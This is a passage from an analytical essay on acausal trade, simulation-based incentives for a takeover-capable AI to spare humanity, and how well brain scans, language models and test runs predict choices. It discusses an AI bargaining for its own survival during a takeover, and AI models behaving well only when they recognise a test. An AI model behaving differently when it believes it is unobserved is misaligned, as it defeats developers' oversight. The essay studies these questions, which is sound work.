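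That objection is stronger against tests run by present-day people than against tests run by a civilisation with a galaxy's resources. Matolcsi adds that an AI can't know how much computing power exists outside its world, or even what the laws of physics are there. In the worst case, the simulators could use a real planet under a false sky and let life evolve on it.

They could also interfere with a simulated AI's reasoning, so that a real AI couldn't trust a calculation suggesting that its world was real. Matolcsi doubts that this would be ethical. The interference would also weaken the scheme, because an AI that distrusts its own reasoning has less reason to trust the argument for sparing anyone.

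A commenter suggested that the AI could keep people alive until it was intelligent enough to work out whether a reward was coming, and kill them then if it was not. Matolcsi's rules exclude this by requiring the AI to commit itself early, when it understands less about who might be watching than it would later.

The AI must also guess who its simulators are. Soares asked why simulators would reward kindness to humans rather than, say, making corkscrews. Roko's argument faces the same difficulty, since different punishers could demand opposite things. Matolcsi answered that the descendants of a civilisation like ours have the most obvious reason to simulate one. Another commenter then asked whether people should be kind to crows, in case the descendants of intelligent crows are simulating us. Matolcsi thought the cases were different because some people alive today want to reward AIs that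 spare humanity and may live to do it, whereas no crow 50 million years ago hoped for simulations that would reward kindness to crows.

### Whether the successful would want to pay

Matolcsi accepts that total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of well-being, should refuse to give up ten planets to save one. Soares guessed that successful civilisations would rather keep the resources, because people can do more with one large universe than with two small ones. But many people care more about the survival of their families and friends than about ten distant planets, and they could give up part of their own share. If everyone now alive received an equal part of the universe, 80 people could together provide one part in 100 million of it.

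Nelson's credibility gap also applies here, because the people who promised to pay would decide whether to do so after the danger had passed. One commenter compared their promise to a child's promise to spend any future fortune on comic books, which the child would ignore as an adult. Matolcsi thought the adult might honour it if the child had asked for only one part in 100 million. The commenter replied that people who value every planet equally would still see that fraction as a real loss. If the AI thinks it has only a 50% chance of being paid, the reward is worth five planets to it instead of 10, and s must exceed 1/6 instead of 1/11.

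Several people also warned against making such a promise before anyone understood what else it might expose people to. By the end of the discussion, Matolcsi had weakened his own promise. He now promised only to remember how frightening the danger had been, and to argue for the scheme if nobody had found a serious new objection.

Ryan raised a further problem, the reverse of Soares's condition. An AI is most dangerous while it is taking over, when it may still be poor at predicting what a distant civilisation would do. If the AI would act the same way whether or not the civilisation was going to reward it, the civilisation gains nothing by rewarding it. Matolcsi hoped that his post would give the AI evidence, since it shows that some people want to carry out the scheme. But the AI needs to know what people will do after the danger has passed, and the post shows only what they said beforehand.

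For an AI that wants only to survive, Matolcsi proposed asking for more. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that served humanity, give it a 50% chance if it merely spared people, and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them unnecessarily. The AI would lose little by complying, since the successor would protect it. But anyone else able to run simulations could make such an AI a similar offer, and in the comments he accepted that this part would probably fail. In February 2026, a post that linked to his proposal was still asking in its title, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*

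### Insurance against failure

Ryan suggested thinking of the payments as insurance. Imagine three planets with intelligent life. Each has a 50% chance of losing control to an AI, independently of the others, and its inhabitants would give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. Before anyone knows which planets will lose control, all three agree that those that keep it will pay the AIs on the others to spare their inhabitants. Everyone then survives unless all three planets lose control, so each planet's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%.

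Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with an obvious tumour who asks to join an insurance pool. Healthy people who have never smoked would refuse him, even if he pointed out that they would have agreed before any of them knew who was ill. More competent civilisations can likewise assess their own prospects before joining, and decline.

Ryan answered that this resembles a counterfactual mugging in which the coin is a digit of pi that the agent could look up. A UDT agent would pay even after looking it up. Soares was not convinced that the cases were alike, because an agent can easily leave a digit of pi out of its reasoning, but its competence affects everything it thinks about. He thought the offer resembled a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the small print.

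Ryan then dropped the assumption that more competent civilisations would join, and considered only those with prospects like ours. Soares gave humanity some chance of success, and Ryan thought that even if the problem was hard, more than one such civilisation in 1,000 would succeed. If one in 1,000 did, each successful civilisation would have to give up about one part in 100,000 of its universe to cover a year's delay for all the rest.

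But insurance works only if the members don't all fail together. In the three-planet example, if a single fact about how hard AI is to control decided the fate of all three, the agreement would leave each planet's chance at 50%. Soares thought this quite likely. He gave a lot of weight to the possibility that a much wiser civilisation could solve the problem but ours, and all those like it, could not. This seems to be the main remaining disagreement, and it is more about the difficulty of controlling AI than about decision theory.

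Even if the scheme works, it may not change what people should do now. Another commenter pointed out that only civilisations that succeed have the resources to give rewards, so the possibility of such rewards makes success more valuable but doesn't remove the need for it.

### Norms instead of trades

Andrew Critch, who had proved the version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited proofs, argued in 2023 that these discussions concentrate too much on simulations and on bargains between two parties. He thought civilisations that can't communicate could reach agreement with less effort by reasoning about each other than by running simulations. He also thought a civilisation would do better to provide what many others value, or to follow rules that nearly all of them would endorse, than to make paperclips for one particular stranger. He called this acausal normalcy.

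Reasoning about what others will conclude from reasoning about you might seem never to end. Critch shows that it can end by using Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem with a shorter proof. Let x be the statement that everyone follows a certain norm, and let □x again mean that there is a proof of x. Suppose that everyone will follow the norm if there is a proof that "□x implies x", so that □(□x → x) → x. The lemma shows that they do follow it:

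1. If x is true, then "□x → x" is true as well. This holds by logic alone.
2. Any proof of x can therefore be extended to a proof of "□x → x". So □x → □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, □(□x → x) → x. Combined with step 2, this gives □x → x.
4. Step 3 is itself a proof of "□x → x", so □(□x → x) is true.
5. By the assumption again, x is true.

The lemma doesn't determine which norms people or aliens will treat in this way. Critch mainly suggests respect for boundaries, such as getting someone's consent before entering their home. Under this norm, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth or filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. He thinks moral philosophers have long done roughly the reasoning he describes when they ask which rules would survive everyone's reflection on them.

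In Critch's account, nobody forecasts a particular agent's choice, and the reward is general good treatment by others who follow the same norms. He doesn't expect these norms to protect people from AI, because he strongly suspects that an AI would not automatically discover and obey them. One reader added that the more powerful an agent is, the less it needs anyone's cooperation. An agent that knew it was the most powerful of all might not need any.

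Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) develops a related idea. The cosmic host is the being or beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. It might include very advanced civilisations, the makers of a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom argues that people may have both moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that respects the host's norms as well as human ones. The people and their AI would have to work out what the host prefers. The host might learn of their conduct by observing it, if we are in a simulation, or by predicting it from far away. The reward would presumably be better treatment by the host, which is less definite than ten planets. Nobody can estimate how sensitive that reward is to people's conduct without knowing what the host wants and how it responds to what newcomers do.

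### Whether acausal trade happens at all

The AI researcher Tom Davidson is more confident that such exchanges take place. He argues in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* that our world is what a civilisation would simulate if it wanted to trade with others it can't affect. We seem to live shortly before people become able to make binding deals, and a simulation of this period would show who ends up in power and what they want. Even if someone is simulating us for entertainment, neighbours who want to trade would offer something in return for that information.

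Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, replied that nobody can yet be sure that acausal trade occurs. He argued that every decision theory has serious problems, so nobody can confidently derive such trade from one. He also distrusted claims that every plausible theory allows it, because decision theorists worked for half a century before anyone considered updateless theories. Even if the trade is possible in principle, he added, our simulators might not follow a theory that recommends it, or we might have nothing they want.

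Davidson answered that acausal trade requires only that some powerful agents follow a decision theory that allows it, whether or not that theory is correct. Evidential and updateless decision theory both seem to allow it, and even agents that follow causal decision theory can trade through simulations.

Wei Dai also raised a free-rider problem. There are too many civilisations for anyone to simulate them all, so a trader can simulate only a sample and decide how to treat the rest based on the sample's average. Each civilisation then has an incentive to accept the benefits and contribute nothing, and if enough do this, the trade collapses.

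In a hypothetical example, a trader simulates 1,000 out of a million civilisations and rewards all million if at least 900 of the sample cooperate. Each civilisation has a one in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, and even then its choice rarely decides the result. Its chance of a reward therefore barely depends on its own choice, unless that choice is correlated with those of many others. If the trader instead rewards only the sampled civilisations that cooperate, cooperating gives a civilisation a one in 1,000 chance of a reward, and refusing gives it none. The reward then has to be worth more than 1,000 times what the civilisation gives up by cooperating.

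Davidson's reply removes part of this difficulty. If every civilisation simulates a million others, each is also simulated a million times on average, however many civilisations there are. Each could help only those it sees helping the civilisations they simulate. A free rider would then lose nearly all of its rewards. He also suggests that a trader could place its own world inside the simulations that its simulated partner runs, so that the partner would be sure to consider it.

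These rules would make cooperation stable once nearly everyone followed them. But if almost nobody else did, a civilisation that started to simulate and reward strangers would use resources on many of them and get little back. Davidson left open whether civilisations could reach this cooperation. It is harder for them than for people on Earth because they can't announce the rules to each other or agree on when to begin.

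## How well people and AI systems are predicted in practice, 2008 to 2026

Researchers have measured how well brain scanners and computer models predict people's choices, though nobody can check how well distant civilisations predict each other. What an accuracy figure means for a reward depends on how many options people had and how often a forecaster who knew nothing about them individually would have been right.

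### Reading a choice from the brain

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues scanned people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The people watched letters that changed every half second, pressed a button with their left or right index finger whenever they felt the urge, then reported which letter had been showing when they decided. In about nine trials out of ten, the reported decision came less than a second before the press. A computer program learned which patterns of brain activity went with each button, and could tell left from right better than chance using activity from 7 seconds before the reported decision. Because blood flow lags behind neural activity, the signal may have begun up to 10 seconds before the reported decision.

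*The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions* (Soon, 2017), a dissertation that includes this study and two later ones, reports an accuracy of about 60% for all three. In one of the later studies, people chose between adding and subtracting instead of between buttons. The other repeated the button experiment with a stronger scanner. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011) reports that repeat in more detail. Across 11 people, its accuracy peaked at 57%, just before the decision.

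The table converts these figures into sensitivity, assuming the forecasts were equally accurate for both options. The cost of complying is still c, and the last column gives the reward needed to get an EDT agent to comply.

| Basis of the forecast | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity, 2011 study | 57% | 0.14 | more than about 7.1c |
| Brain activity, Soon's summary of three studies | about 60% | about 0.2 | more than about 5c |
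| The person's previous choice, without a scanner | 64.1% | 0.28 | more than about 3.5c |

Any of these would be more than enough at the stakes in Newcomb's problem. In the 1993 experiment, strangers who had talked for half an hour also did better than the scanners, with a sensitivity of about 0.29, though they were predicting a different kind of choice.

The last row comes from critics of the scanner studies. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes*, point out that people who try to choose at random switch too often, about 60% of the time. In two such experiments, a program given only a person's previous choice predicted the next one with 61.6% and 64.1% accuracy. The brain patterns might therefore have reflected people's previous choices, and 50% may be the wrong baseline. Bode and colleagues had tested for this and found a departure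 from random order in only one of 110 five-minute runs, and people waited about 30 seconds between presses. But each run contained only about 11 presses, and they accept that such a short series limits what the test can detect.

The dispute matters for incentives as well as for neuroscience. If a forecast depends only on the previous button press, someone who remembers that press and knows the method has no more reason to comply than people whose choices were predicted from whether they grew up in a town.

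It is also hard to apply these results to Newcomb's problem. Soon and colleagues tested 36 people and scanned only 14, chosen because they pressed both buttons about equally often without being told to. The accuracy figures come from the most informative places in the brain, which tends to make them too high. Bode and colleagues found that the informative patterns differed from person to person. They trained their program on nine of each person's ten runs, or about 100 presses, before testing it on the tenth, whereas someone facing Newcomb's problem chooses only once. Nothing depended on which button people pressed, so they had no reason to prefer either. Someone choosing between boxes does have reasons, and a predictor could learn about them without a scanner.

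The program in these studies classified the presses after the scan was over, which is too late to decide whether to fill a box. In *Predicting Decisions in Human Social Interactions Using Real-Time fMRI and Pattern Classification*, Hollmann, Rieger and colleagues (2011) combined scanning with immediate classification to find out which way someone was leaning during a negotiation. Even a forecast made 7 seconds before a choice may come too late for a fair test, because Neal requires that the chooser have ample time to think after the boxes are filled. He dismisses as ridiculous a proposal to build Newcomb's predictor from electrical signals that appear less than half a second before a person is aware of deciding.

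Those electrical signals include the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that starts before a voluntary movement. Researchers once took its onset to be the moment when the brain decides. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (2023) examines a newer view, in which random fluctuations build up until they cross a threshold, and the decision happens only then. The evidence for this view is so far indirect, and *Probing for intentions* (2025) describes the meaning of the signal as contested. If the patterns in the scanner studies arise in a similar way, that would help explain why predictions made several seconds ahead are only modestly accurate, since a person who was leaning toward one choice by chance would still have time to shift toward the other.

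### Simulating a person from an interview

Researchers can also use a language model to predict someone from what that person says. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The same people answered a long social survey, took a personality test and played economic games for money. The researchers then gave a language model each person's interview and told it to answer as that person would.

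The early version of this work became known for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is normalised, meaning that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants were at repeating their own answers two weeks later. A revised version of the work, which uses Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Opus 5.5, gives the unnormalised figures for 150 survey questions.

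| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Giving everyone the sample's commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
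| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Normalising the scores so that participants' own consistency counts as 100% makes every method look more accurate. On this scale, the simulation from interviews and surveys scores about 92%, and giving everyone the most common answer scores about 75%. A forecaster who knows the individual is 13.5 percentage points more accurate than one who knows only the sample. These figures can't be converted into sensitivity, as the button presses were, because many questions had more than two possible answers.

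The results bear on whether prediction needs a full simulation. An average transcript contained about 6,500 words, a tiny record of a person, and when Park and colleagues removed 80% of it at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Predicting answers from such evidence is closer to how Lloyd's wife foresaw his lunch order than to copying anyone's deliberations.

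But the simulations failed on the choices most like those a predictor would want to reward. In the economic games, which included a prisoner's dilemma, Park and colleagues measured how far each forecast was from what the person did, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation from interviews and surveys missed by 0.29 on average, slightly more than the 0.28 from predicting the sample's average for everyone. The simulated players stayed too close to whatever would earn the most money. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first by 0.21. Models trained on other people's choices had the smallest errors of any forecasts, 0.24 or 0.25, but they did it by giving nearly everyone the same answer, which would have made them almost useless as a basis for rewards.

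### Predicting a population

A model can also predict a group's behaviour well but its individual members' behaviour poorly. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that uses no interviews and no individual training records. The system correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in 84.3% of cases, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On questions it hadn't been trained on, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have had to move to a different option to match the real distribution, compared with about 5.6% when the national figure was used for every group.

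Suppose such a system correctly estimated that 55% of women and 45% of men would take only the closed box. If it then predicted that every woman would take only the closed box and every man would take both boxes, it would be right about only 55% of individuals.

Centaur, a language model trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments, is meant to predict individual choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) present it in *Centaur* as a "foundation model of human cognition". It has been applied to the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to a particular second choice, which may earn a reward. Some people plan ahead using what they know about which first choice leads where, while others repeat whatever they did before the last reward. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of claims like the one in *Centaur*, reports that when Centaur plays the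 task by itself, its simulated players divide between these strategies much as people do, which is a success at the level of the population.

The critique reports a mean negative log-likelihood of 0.51 for Centaur on individual choices in this task. This score is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the options people choose. With natural logarithms, a model that gave even odds on every choice between two options would score 0.69. A model that always gave 60% to the option the person went on to choose would score 0.51, and its favored option would be correct every time. But a model that was certain and correct about a quarter of the choices, and gave even odds on the rest, would score 0.52 and, guessing on the rest, would be right only 62.5% of the time on average. The score therefore doesn't determine a model's accuracy or sensitivity.

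*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. Centaur offers no mechanism by which people reach their choices, and it would probably do well on any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. The objection makes no difference to an EDT agent. But on MacAskill's reading of FDT, an FDT agent who accepted it might take one box if the predictor copied the agent's reasoning and both boxes if the predictor was Centaur, even if the two were equally accurate.

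### Testing copies of an AI system

An AI system whose program and learned parameters are fixed is much easier to predict than a person. Its developer can copy it, and a copy given the same input and random numbers will produce the same output if the computer does the arithmetic in the same way. A developer who releases a model only if its copies behave well in tests is therefore a predictor in the sense of Newcomb's problem, with release as the reward. The developer has an ordinary motive for making this prediction, since it would be held responsible for harm caused by a badly behaved model. Even a CDT agent in the model's position has a reason to behave well if it values being released and can't tell whether it is in a test, because behaving well may cause its release.

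Testing a copy of a model may fail to predict how the model behaves in use, for three reasons. Users will make requests that the testers didn't think of, and a copy's response to one request is only indirect evidence about its response to another. A model that recognises a test may behave well during the test but differently in use. Language models also normally choose their words partly at random, so a single run shows only one of a model's possible responses.

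More runs reduce the effect of randomness, as they did for the player in the money-doubling game who simulated a partner twice. Suppose a developer tests a model on requests just like real ones and releases it only if it never does some forbidden thing in those tests.

| How often the model does the forbidden thing | Chance of passing 100 tests | Chance of passing 300 tests | Expected cases in a million uses |
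|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | less than 0.01% | practically zero | 100,000 |
| 1 run in 100 | about 37% | about 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | about 99% | about 97% | 100 |

With 300 tests, misbehaving in one run out of 100 lowers a model's chance of release by 95 percentage points, but misbehaving in one run out of 10,000 lowers it by only 3. The threat of not being released therefore deters common misbehaviour well and rare misbehaviour hardly at all, even though a widely used model has many chances to do rare things. Testing an exact copy of the model doesn't remove this limit, because the developer wants to predict a million runs from only 300.

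### People who are told that a program has predicted them

In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem and told them that a computer program had already predicted their choice. Most took only the closed box. Shafir and Tversky thought this was partly because of uncertainty. Someone who would take both boxes if they knew the closed one was full, and would do the same if they knew it was empty, may not think through either case when they don't know which is true. Neal hopes that describing exactly how a predictor works will make people less prone to this.

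In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran a much larger test, with 1,305 people in four studies. One box held $1, and the other held $3 or nothing. Some people were told that an AI system had already set the contents of the second box based on its prediction of their choice, as in Newcomb's problem. Others were told that a random device had set the contents. In the first study, 41% of the people in the AI group left the dollar, compared with 26% in the random group. In the second study, the figures were 42% to 45% with the AI and 15.3% with the random device. The random groups were just as uncertain about what was in the box, so uncertainty alone can't explain the difference.

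EDT doesn't explain it easily either. At these stakes, an EDT agent should leave the dollar only if sensitivity exceeds one third, which means accuracy above 66.7%. Nobody had told the participants how accurate the AI was, and when asked after choosing, those in the AI groups of the second study put it at about 62% on average. On that estimate,

- taking one box is worth 0.62 × $3 = $1.86;
- taking both is worth $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14.

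Naito and Shirado found no significant difference in estimates of the predictor's accuracy between those who took one box and those who took both, although some individuals may have believed in a much better predictor. They suggest that one-boxers also had a stronger tendency to act as they expected themselves to. People who thought the AI might predict their choice may also not have worked out whether 62% accuracy was high enough to justify taking one box. One-boxers scored higher on AI literacy, and beliefs about free will made no difference.

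No AI had actually predicted the participants' choices, so they were responding only to the claim that one had. About 43% of people in the AI groups gave up a dollar, which reduces the group's earnings by 10.7% if the researchers always fill the box and by 42.9% if they always leave it empty. Someone may therefore be able to get some compliance by saying that a program has predicted people's choices, even if it hasn't.

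The effect also occurs with human predictors. In the third study, people made hypothetical choices in situations such as a job interview. They chose the equivalent of one box in 36.6% of cases when a human expert had made the prediction, 26.7% when an AI had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction.

In the fourth study, people played five rounds and saw the result of each. For half of them, the supposed AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so anyone who took only one got nothing. One-boxing fell over the rounds, but 30.6% still took one box in the last round, twice the share in the random groups of the second study. As more people took both boxes, the fixed prediction was right more often. Accuracy across both halves of the study rose from 50.7% to 59.2% even though the program had learned nothing, so someone who saw only the final rounds might have thought it had some skill.

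### Language models on Newcomb's problem

In 2024 Oesterheld and several colleagues published a set of questions to test language models on Newcomb-like problems. Some have answers that all decision theorists accept, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case. Others are about what an agent should do where the theories disagree. Answers to the second kind varied between models, and those from models that did better on the first kind tended to agree with evidential decision theory.

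The models in that study are now several generations old. Language models also learn from decades of written argument about Newcomb's problem, so their answers may reflect those arguments more than how the models would choose in a situation they didn't recognise.

A developer could test this at very little cost by putting a model in a real Newcomb problem. The developer would run one copy to make the forecast, set the reward accordingly, and then let a second copy choose. Taking one box wouldn't show that the model favoured EDT, because if it couldn't tell which copy it was and wanted the second copy to be rewarded, CDT would recommend the same choice. To separate the two theories, the developer would have to tell the second copy truthfully that the forecast had already been made, and give the first copy some other reason to answer as the second would.
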